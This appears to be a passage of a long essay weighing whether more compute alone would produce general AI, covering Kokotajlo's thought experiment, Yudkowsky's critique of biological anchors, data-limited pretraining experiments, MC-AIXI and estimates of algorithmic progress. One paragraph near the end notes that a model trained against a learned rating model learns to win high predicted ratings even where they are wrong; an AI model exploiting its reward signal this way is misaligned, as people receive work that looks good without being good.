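Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2020 in this scenario at 90%. His reasoning pointed to 99%, but he lowered the number out of caution. Cotra's estimate implied about 50%, and Carlsmith's was 65%. These differences affect real-world forecasts. Kokotajlo calculated that a chance of 80% would move Cotra's median date from about 2050 to about 2040, because much more of the probability would fall on amounts of compute that companies will reach sooner.

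After talking to people who disagreed, he lowered his estimate to 80% and described how the projects could fail. Language models had improved steadily with size, but this might level off, which would hurt the first two projects most. He gave about a 10% chance that training on short tasks would produce impressive chatbots that still couldn't carry out long plans. He kept another 5% for surprises, such as a shortage of data or some special mental structure that even the evolutionary search would miss.

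### What would all those steps buy?

One reviewer in the discussion thought that Kokotajlo had asked a valuable question but hadn't answered it. Kokotajlo lists the inputs to the five projects and leaves the reader to work out the results. The reviewer thought one could replace the whole description of Skunkworks with a remark that more compute would presumably help engineering simulations.

The same reviewer scaled Amp down to GPT-3's training budget. That would allow about 1,600 programs over 1,600 generations, with each program calling the model 10,000 times. Nobody expected this to transform the world. Kokotajlo gave no reason to think that the crucial number of generations lies between 1,600 and the more impressive-sounding 50,000. He agreed that a fuller account would be worth having, but said he had lacked the time to write one and had been wary of arguing in public that particular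 designs for powerful AI would work.

The most serious weakness of the thought experiment is that its numbers will persuade only readers who already believe that compute produces intelligence. A better argument would connect compute to ability at scales people have measured, then extrapolate. Kokotajlo did this briefly for language models, but predicting how well a model guesses text is still some way from predicting what it could do in the world.

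Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found a small-scale test of one of the projects, using the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each, at Neuromorph's level of detail, would take about 3×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, or about $3 of computing. Shah asked why nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm if the method works for people.

Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron. A worm's genes can specify what each of its 302 neurons does, but a person has too many neurons for that, so human genes must rely on general rules. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the search would cost only $300. He expected the human version to fail on details that nobody would notice until they tried, such as how to connect the simulated brain to its senses. Kokotajlo had ranked Neuromorph as the least promising of the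 five but still thought it more likely than not to work. The worm example is good evidence against that estimate, but it has little bearing on OmegaStar or Amp, which scale up programs that already worked.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought that no calculation of Cotra's kind could work, and made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can't measure the second well and know almost nothing about the third.

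Yudkowsky compared the anchors to predicting that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would make that prediction, because brains and computers use energy in very different ways, and he thought they use computation just as differently.

The comparison shows that an estimate based on the brain can't by itself predict when artificial general intelligence will arrive. But it goes too far, because an electricity supply doesn't make a computer learn anything, while more compute has repeatedly made neural networks more capable.

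Yudkowsky's historical test is harder to answer. Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two or three years. If that had held since 2006, he reasoned, somebody using only that year's techniques could have built a professional-level Go program with just 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program. He thought this was absurd. In 2006, networks with many layers didn't train properly, and making them wider didn't help much. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 separate models because nobody knew how to turn extra compute into one much better model.

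If Yudkowsky is right, the result of the thought experiment depends heavily on which year's algorithms it uses. A trillion times more compute might have done little for the standard methods of 2006 but a great deal for those of 2020, which keep improving as they are scaled up.

Yudkowsky accepted that compute could make up for ignorance, but on his estimates the amount needed falls as people learn more. He suggested that somebody in 1960 with a hypercomputer could have got AGI by running a vast evolutionary tournament among programs, using perhaps 10<sup>43</sup> operations. By 2021, researchers had gradient descent, which improves a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. He estimated that this had cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, and expected later discoveries to bring it closer to the compute needed to run a single brain.

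Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended Cotra's method as useful in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He argued, much as Cotra had, that by the time somebody can afford the brute-force route, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. New ideas would make her dates too late but wouldn't make the calculation worthless. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 was impressive for its time, when most people ignored the possibility.

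An upper bound is valid only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky doubted it would, and guessed that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the existing design probably would work, given enough compute and decades of refinement. So they mainly disagreed about whether networks would keep improving with scale.

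### Looking back from December 2026

Five years of larger training runs have tested part of this. Grok 4's training run in 2025, the largest known to Epoch AI, used 5,000 times Kokotajlo's starting point of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which covers 3.7 of his twelve orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about 3.6 times a year. Extrapolating at that rate from mid-2025 gives about 3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by December 2026, although this is not the size of a known run.

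| Training run | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above 10<sup>23</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3×10<sup>23</sup> | 0.5 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2×10<sup>25</sup> | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | 3.7 |
| Extrapolation to December 2026 | 3×10<sup>27</sup> | 4.5 |
| Kokotajlo's hypothetical | 10<sup>35</sup> | 12 |

So companies have probably used between a third and two-fifths of the twelve orders of magnitude. A run of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would still be about 30 million times larger than the extrapolated one. With compute growing 3.6 times a year, companies would reach that size around 2040, if they could keep paying for it.

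Cotra's lifetime anchor is the only one that real training runs have approached. Grok 4 used half of that anchor's original median of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the extrapolated run would exceed it. But she was asking about the algorithms of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives similar figures. Over six and a half years, that would be worth about three orders of magnitude of compute. The largest run of late 2026 would then be equivalent to between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP with 2020's methods, close to the median of the short-horizon anchor.

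That conversion assumes that a better algorithm is interchangeable with more compute, which Yudkowsky's Go example calls into question. Some of the new methods may have given models abilities that GPT-3 would not have gained from any affordable amount of compute. For example, since about 2024 developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. Kokotajlo's fairy also sped up every computer, so researchers could have tried millions of ideas at full scale, whereas real companies can afford only a few of the largest runs.

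Even so, the evidence supports Cotra and Kokotajlo on the main point. Models kept improving with scale well past GPT-4, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess, although nobody has tried the original GPT design at the size of a brain. Using a tiny fraction of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, developers have also built much of what Kokotajlo imagined for Amp, including models that write code, use the web and delegate work to copies of themselves. By early 2026, AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours. Much of their training was next-word prediction, so skills learned over short horizons seem to carry over to longer tasks better than Cotra's long-horizon anchor assumed. But developers also trained them on longer tasks, so next-word prediction explains only part of their ability.

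Cotra's date was too late, as Yudkowsky had argued, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 update of her model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. But the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought would make her calculation obsolete had not appeared when *What Happened With Bio Anchors* came out.

A company could run a small part of the original experiment today by training a network with GPT-3's exact design using thousands of times more compute. It would have little commercial reason to do so and would also need to find enough training text.

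## Experiments with plentiful compute and limited data

Training text is now scarce enough that researchers study the shortage directly. They hold the amount of data fixed, add compute and measure how much a program still improves. The results are better evidence than guesses, though they can't establish what a machine with unlimited compute would do. Earlier work on a cut-down version of AIXI showed that an agent can be limited by too little experience as well as too little compute.

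### A version of AIXI that runs

AIXI considers every program that might be its environment and every future that might follow from its actions. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both steps with ones that need less computation and called the result MC-AIXI.

MC-AIXI predicts with small decision trees instead of programs. Each tree uses the most recent bits of the agent's history, 96 at most, to give a probability for the next bit. A method called context tree weighting averages the predictions of a vast number of these trees at once, giving simpler trees more weight, much as Solomonoff induction does with programs. MC-AIXI plans by simulating 250 to 25,000 possible futures before each move, depending on the game, and runs more simulations for the actions that have turned out well so far.

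Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's true location 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average. After listening twice and getting the same answer, opening it gains about 6.7. A good player therefore has to plan several moves ahead.

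MC-AIXI came close to the best possible play in eight of the games, but it needed very different resources for each:

| Game | Turns of experience | Imagined futures per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

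The agent needed 200 times as much experience for the poker game as for the tiger game, but only a hundredth as much search. The best poker strategy earns only 1/18 of a chip per round on average, so the agent probably had to see a great many hands before it could tell the pattern from luck. A faster computer would have helped a lot with the tiger game but hardly at all with poker.

The agent's search method also affected its score. In a longer version of the tiger game, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up before it can open a door. MC-AIXI averaged 3.97 points per turn. With a simpler search that simulated the same number of futures, it averaged −0.97.

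The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Its score rose with more experience and more search. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues were optimistic that more compute would improve it further. They also warned that it would do badly in any world that small trees can't predict, and thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. More search wouldn't fix that, because the agent would still be planning with a bad model. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) tackles the problem by letting people supply background knowledge as logical statements.

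### Two hundred million tokens and no limit on compute

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers have mostly trained them on each token about once. Developers can also train a model on the same text repeatedly, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that repeated text is almost as good as fresh text only for about four passes, after which the benefit shrinks quickly.

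In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They chose the question because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while web text was growing by only 3%. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. They judged each model by its validation loss, which is its average prediction error on text it had not trained on.

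They first followed the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Extra passes helped a model with 300 million parameters for a while, but then its loss began to rise. It was overfitting, or learning accidental details of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Larger models also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss the recipe reached was 3.75, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 43 equally likely next tokens.

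The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step of training. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it back up, so accidental details tend to fade. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their two largest models did best at 3.2, more than 30 times as strong. With each model's settings tuned in this way, larger models were always better, and the losses closely fitted a simple formula:

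loss = 0.05 / N<sup>1.02</sup> + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks as the model grows, while the second stays the same:

| Parameters | First term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0500 | 3.480 |
| 10 billion | 0.0048 | 3.435 |
| 100 billion | 0.0005 | 3.430 |

Increasing a model from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion lowers the loss by 0.045, but increasing it from 10 billion to 100 billion lowers the loss by only 0.004. No model would get below 3.43, the curve's asymptote. Kim and colleagues trained nothing larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

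### Lowering the floor

A developer who reaches this floor can still use more compute to train an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained each model in their ensembles on the same text, from a different random start. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted floor for a single model of unlimited size.

This is surprising because every model in the ensemble was trained on the same text. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that several clues in the data may each be enough to make a prediction. A single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones, so averaging their outputs uses more of the evidence.

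The loss again fell toward a floor as they added members, so they could estimate the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. Large ensembles did better when their members were trained with more passes through the text and weaker weight decay than was best for a lone model, although this made each member overfit more.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
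| Standard recipe, best result | 3.75 | 43 |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 31 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 | 26 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 24 |

Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or just over a billion tokens, to match the last row. That estimate relies on extrapolating to unlimited compute. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated saving stayed above fivefold.

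Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to make its own prediction. Kim and colleagues reduced this with distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the distilled model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run, so most of the extra compute was needed only for training.

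The best ensemble also beat the best model from the standard recipe by an average of 9% on three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physical knowledge. Kim and colleagues chose their methods before looking at these tests, so they could not have tuned the methods to suit the tests.

They also trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly better than the 39.2% that a single model achieved with all 73 billion tokens. But not all of the gain came from extra compute. A single model trained on the 4 billion tokens with the original settings scored 30.6%, ten points below the ensemble. About four of those points came from updating the model after smaller batches of text, one from repeating the text and five from combining eight models. The model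 trained on 73 billion tokens had none of these improvements.

### The Slowrun records

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens and the lowest validation loss wins. The track with the highest compute limit allows up to 64 H100 chips for a week, about 100,000 times the compute of a basic single pass through the text.

The first entry, in February 2026, was a single model with strong weight decay. It trained in 47 minutes for about $12 and reached a loss of 3.402. On March 19, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much as a standard model would from a billion tokens, using a tenth of the data. By late April the record loss was 3.001, reached after 68 hours on 32 chips.

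*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026) describes Q Labs' next method, which lowered the loss to 2.987. The method repeatedly disturbs a model and lets it settle again, saving a copy each time, instead of training every member from scratch. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. The method then uses a small amount of text that none of the copies trained on to set each copy's weight. Mandal and colleagues took the idea of combining many models of the same data partly from Solomonoff induction.

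Their results separate the effect of the method from the effect of compute:

| Method | Passes through the text | Loss | Equivalent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained models | 256 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| New method | 256 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| New method | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

Changing the method without adding passes over the data lowered the loss by 0.044. Nearly quadrupling the number of passes then lowered it by another 0.016. The model in the largest run processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, and learned about as much as the reference model learns from 1.3 billion unique tokens.

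Q Labs' multiples are larger than Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving, but the two use different baselines. Q Labs compares its entries with nanochat, a simple open-source training program that reaches a loss of 4.73 with 100 million tokens. By that measure, the first $12 entry already did as well as nanochat would do with about 390 million tokens. Kim and colleagues compared their ensembles with a standard recipe they had carefully tuned, which leaves less room for improvement.

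### When extra compute makes a model worse

With the wrong settings, using more compute can make a model worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the usual scaling law, the formula that relates a model's loss to its size and data. The penalty grows with the size of the model and the number of passes over the data. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%.

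*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) applied this recipe to 100 million tokens. The loss reached its minimum of 3.35 at about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 could in theory perform in under an hour and a half. According to the fitted law, more compute would raise the loss, even with the best choice of model size and number of passes over the data.

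Baron and colleagues traced the problem to settings that stayed the same as the models grew. They worked out how weight decay and the size of each training step should change with scale, and added ensembles. The loss fell to 3.27 at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and below 3.20 at 10<sup>20</sup>, and it kept falling with more compute. Under the old recipe, compute beyond the first 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP was useless, though a developer could have avoided any harm from it by stopping at the best point.

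### Larger models need data more

Before these experiments, developers usually relied on a scaling law called Chinchilla, which adds up separate costs for a small model and for limited data:

loss = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / U<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. Because the formula adds separate terms for N and U, it implies that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the loss by the same amount for models of every size.

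Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, checked this with five sizes of model, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text. The penalty for having less text grew with the size of the model. This makes sense, because a small model can't absorb everything in 100 million tokens anyway, so it gains little from more. A large model has room to spare. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a formula that links the two costs:

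loss = E + (A / N<sup>ρ</sup> + B / U<sup>ρ/(1+α)</sup>)<sup>α/ρ</sup>

When the model is small, the A term dominates the bracket and more text makes little difference. When the model is very large, the A term almost disappears and the loss depends on the text. The number ρ determines how sharply the limit on the loss shifts from model size to text. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to results from 100, 200 and 300 million tokens and used it to predict the losses at 400 million. The formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better.

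Developers with more compute can train larger models, and they lose more when they run short of data.

Xu and colleagues also got more from the same text by hiding random tokens in a second copy of each passage and training the model on both copies. This makes the model rely less on incidental details, and it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

### How far the floor can move

In all these experiments, adding compute to one method brought smaller and smaller gains, while changing the method shifted the limit those gains approached. So a developer with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute still has to choose an algorithm, and that choice could matter more than adding hardware. Nobody knows how far better methods could push the limit. People learn language from far less text than models do, which suggests that there is a lot of room for improvement, although people also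 learn by seeing and doing.

Compute can also help find a better method. A program could try thousands of training recipes and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, and the Slowrun rules encourage such evolutionary search. Someone would have to write the program and decide which recipes it may consider. The program would also need fresh text for scoring, because trying enough recipes on the same validation text would start to overfit to that text too.

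The evidence comes from small models. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion tokens of text in their main experiments, and Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers some support at a larger scale. In models with 8 billion parameters, a change to the network's design cut the number of tokens needed to reach a given score on a broad test of knowledge by about 30%, from the trillion that the original design needed. But those runs did not hold the data fixed and add compute, so they show only that the algorithm still affects how much data a model needs.

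The floors are less certain than the measured losses. Kim and colleagues fitted the 3.43 curve, which has three adjustable numbers, to just four models. Repeating the runs with different random starts moved such estimates by up to 0.02. The 3.17 figure comes from a curve drawn through four points, each itself the predicted end of another curve. Extrapolating to infinite text is riskier still. Kim and colleagues' fits imply a loss of about 1.9, while Xu and colleagues' formula gives about 0.3. Both groups used text from the same collection, and differences in their set-ups could hardly explain such a large gap.

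Reducing loss is also far from achieving general ability. The models in these experiments are so limited that researchers have to test them on easy questions. Xu and colleagues reported that the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would get 50%. A lower minimum loss in predicting text makes a better language model, but nobody has measured what loss, if any, would correspond to AGI.

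### Compute that makes its own data

In some fields, a computer can produce as much data as needed. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It used its network to guide a search for good moves, then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and who won. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialized chips, and it overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours.

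AlphaZero could do this because it had the rules. From them it could work out which moves were legal, what each move led to and who had won, so it needed no outside data. MC-AIXI had to learn the rules of its games from experience and could not practice reliably until it had.

Developers now use a related method to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one model's score on a difficult American high school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. People still supplied the problems, but the model used compute to generate its own solutions instead of learning from human-written ones.

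This kind of training can level off too. Later in 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities reported experiments with it that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Performance rose with compute along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. Kim and colleagues found a very similar pattern with text.

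*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses a second model as a teacher to get more out of a set of problems on which ordinary training had stopped helping. On new number puzzles, the student model was more likely than a model given further ordinary training to solve a puzzle at least once in 8 or 32 attempts, but no more likely to solve it in a single attempt.

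A developer can remove the limit set by a fixed list of problems if a computer can also generate new ones. Generating them is easy for number puzzles but harder for research mathematics, where a program can check a proof more easily than it can identify theorems worth proving.

Without a reliable check, extra compute produces more attempts but no way to tell which are good. Kim and colleagues showed that unchecked output can still help a little. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a second model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The generated text could help the second model make better use of the original text, but it contained no new observations of the world. Other researchers have found that models get worse when trained repeatedly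 on their own output with no real text mixed in.

For tasks like writing a business plan, a developer can train a second model to predict how people would rate the first model's work. The first model then learns to produce work that gets high predicted ratings, even where the predictions are wrong, and longer training can make those errors worse. Asking people directly is more reliable but slower, and finding out whether the plan succeeds could take years.

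An accurate simulation would solve this problem wherever somebody could build one. A computer far larger than physics allows might simulate a patient in enough detail to test a drug without a clinical trial. But the programmer would have to specify the initial state of the patient's body, which would require measurements of a real person.

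## The record of compute and algorithms in AI progress

Researchers who study the history of AI can't hold compute, algorithms or data fixed, so they have to work out afterwards how much each contributed to progress.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known reading of that history is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that this is because compute keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A researcher who treats the available compute as fixed can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge. This works for a while, but much more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and methods that can use it then perform better.

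Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" includes chess among its cases. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from their own games. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, teams that used statistics and far more calculation beat teams that used human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to program systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but later switched to networks that learned what to look for.

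Sutton claims that search and learning beat hand-built knowledge in the long run, which is much weaker than claiming that compute is enough. Someone could accept this and still think that no existing method would reach AGI on any machine. Sutton also advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover things, because he thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down. Finding such methods is an algorithmic problem. He also chose his cases with hindsight and did not count the methods that used a lot of compute and failed, which weakens his evidence.

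Genewein and colleagues restate the lesson as an argument about search. If learning searches through possible models and planning searches through possible futures, then more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. They object that brute force fails in nearly all realistic domains, as it does in chess, and they credit the breakthroughs to better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and simplified models.

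The two views are closer than they seem, because on either one, compute helps only through a method that can use it. AlphaZero used a lot of compute to learn which chess positions were promising, as Sutton would expect, but somebody had to devise the training procedure, which is Genewein and colleagues' point. How much of the progress to credit to compute and how much to methods remains an open question.

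### Three growth rates and their product

Genewein and colleagues divide recent growth into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, a rate that has held for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Algorithms have improved so much that developers need only about a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. The three effects compound, so one multiplies them:

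1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. The product is the growth in "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new training recipe needs a third as much compute as the old one, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the new recipe counts as 3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of effective compute.

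| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 times | 8 times | 17% |
| Spending | 2.5 times | 98 times | 38% |
| Algorithms | 3 times | 243 times | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25 times | 180,000 times | 100% |

The last column compares the factors on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. By these figures, algorithms contributed a little less than half of the growth. Genewein and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimate of 6 times a year for algorithms, which would raise their share to 58%. The hardware figures are less uncertain, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 5 times a year, above the 3.75 that the first two factors imply.

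Researchers estimate the algorithm factor indirectly. They measure how much models improved, subtract what extra compute should have achieved, and credit the rest to algorithms. Epoch AI found that the error ranges of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One common approach is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls, but this can give implausible results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, which over twelve months would be a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million times. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

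*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies partly on a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition, and training small models for longer so that they cost less to run, so they are a poor guide to progress in algorithms.

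### Gains that appear only at scale

Even the moderate estimates imply surprisingly large gains in efficiency. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have fairly similar designs.

Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the improvements behind that gain. They trained small networks with and without particular innovations, such as better ways of tracking word order, and measured how much compute each one saved. Most gave a gain of less than 2 times. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7 times, but the innovations overlapped, and together they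 gave only 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for things they had not tested, the team could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

They then repeated the comparison at several scales. The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, and the newer one was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute of a leading model in 2023 gave these gains:

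| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both matter more as compute grows. This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that efficiency gains come largely from many small changes. However, the largest network in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. The total is also a factor of 6.5 below Ho and colleagues' estimate.

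If gains do depend on scale, the neat multiplication of compute and algorithms breaks down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of how capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and training compute T:

usual model: C = A × T

alternative: C = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative model, "min" means the smaller of A and T, so a better algorithm helps only up to the amount of compute behind it. Suppose the algorithm's quality, A, is 100 and compute, T, is 10. Capability, C, is then 10 × 10 = 100. If the developer raises T to 100 and leaves the algorithm alone, capability rises to 10,000. A researcher who believes the usual model will divide C by T, get 10 before and 100 after, and report that algorithms improved tenfold, even though the algorithm did not change. If the developer had instead improved the algorithm from 100 to 1,000 and kept T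 at 10, capability would have stayed at 100.

This is a deliberately extreme case, but it shows why the 45% in the earlier table may include gains that came from adding compute. Giving compute all the credit would be equally misleading, because the same compute would have achieved much less without the transformer. The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of ever larger modern models would seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

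Compute and algorithms may each influence the other. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had reason to look for designs that would suit it. Compute also helps them recognize a good design, because an idea that works well only at scale looks unremarkable in a small test. Conversely, Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint.

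In the fitted curves, the LSTM falls further and further behind but never stops improving, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that both designs approach the same lowest loss, 1.9. Under that assumption, the choice between the two would make no difference to the loss given unlimited compute and text. But they did not measure this shared lowest loss, and in experiments with limited text, the lowest loss did depend on the method.

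### How much of the progress was better data?

Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, and Epoch AI largely agrees. Companies now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and have strong models generate text for weaker ones. In an early case of this last method, called distillation, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's ability using 3% of the training compute.

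The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the different combinations. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) reports that better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gains would give a factor of 44, but they overlapped, so going from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair improved efficiency by a factor of about 15 in total, or 1.57 a year.

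The paper warns against concluding that the recipes hardly mattered. Large training runs tend to break down or run out of memory, and the paper argues that the main achievement of recent model design was making much larger amounts of compute usable. Its experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, too little to show this benefit. It also suggests that careful filtering probably helps small models most, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

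If much of the progress in AI came from data, the history is weaker evidence than it seems that compute alone would be enough. Developers can use compute to filter text or generate more, but people wrote the original text. Most of the collections in the experiment were selections from the same scrape of the web, and filtering a fixed collection can improve it only so far.

### Compute at the frontier

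The balance between compute and algorithms looks different for the very best models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

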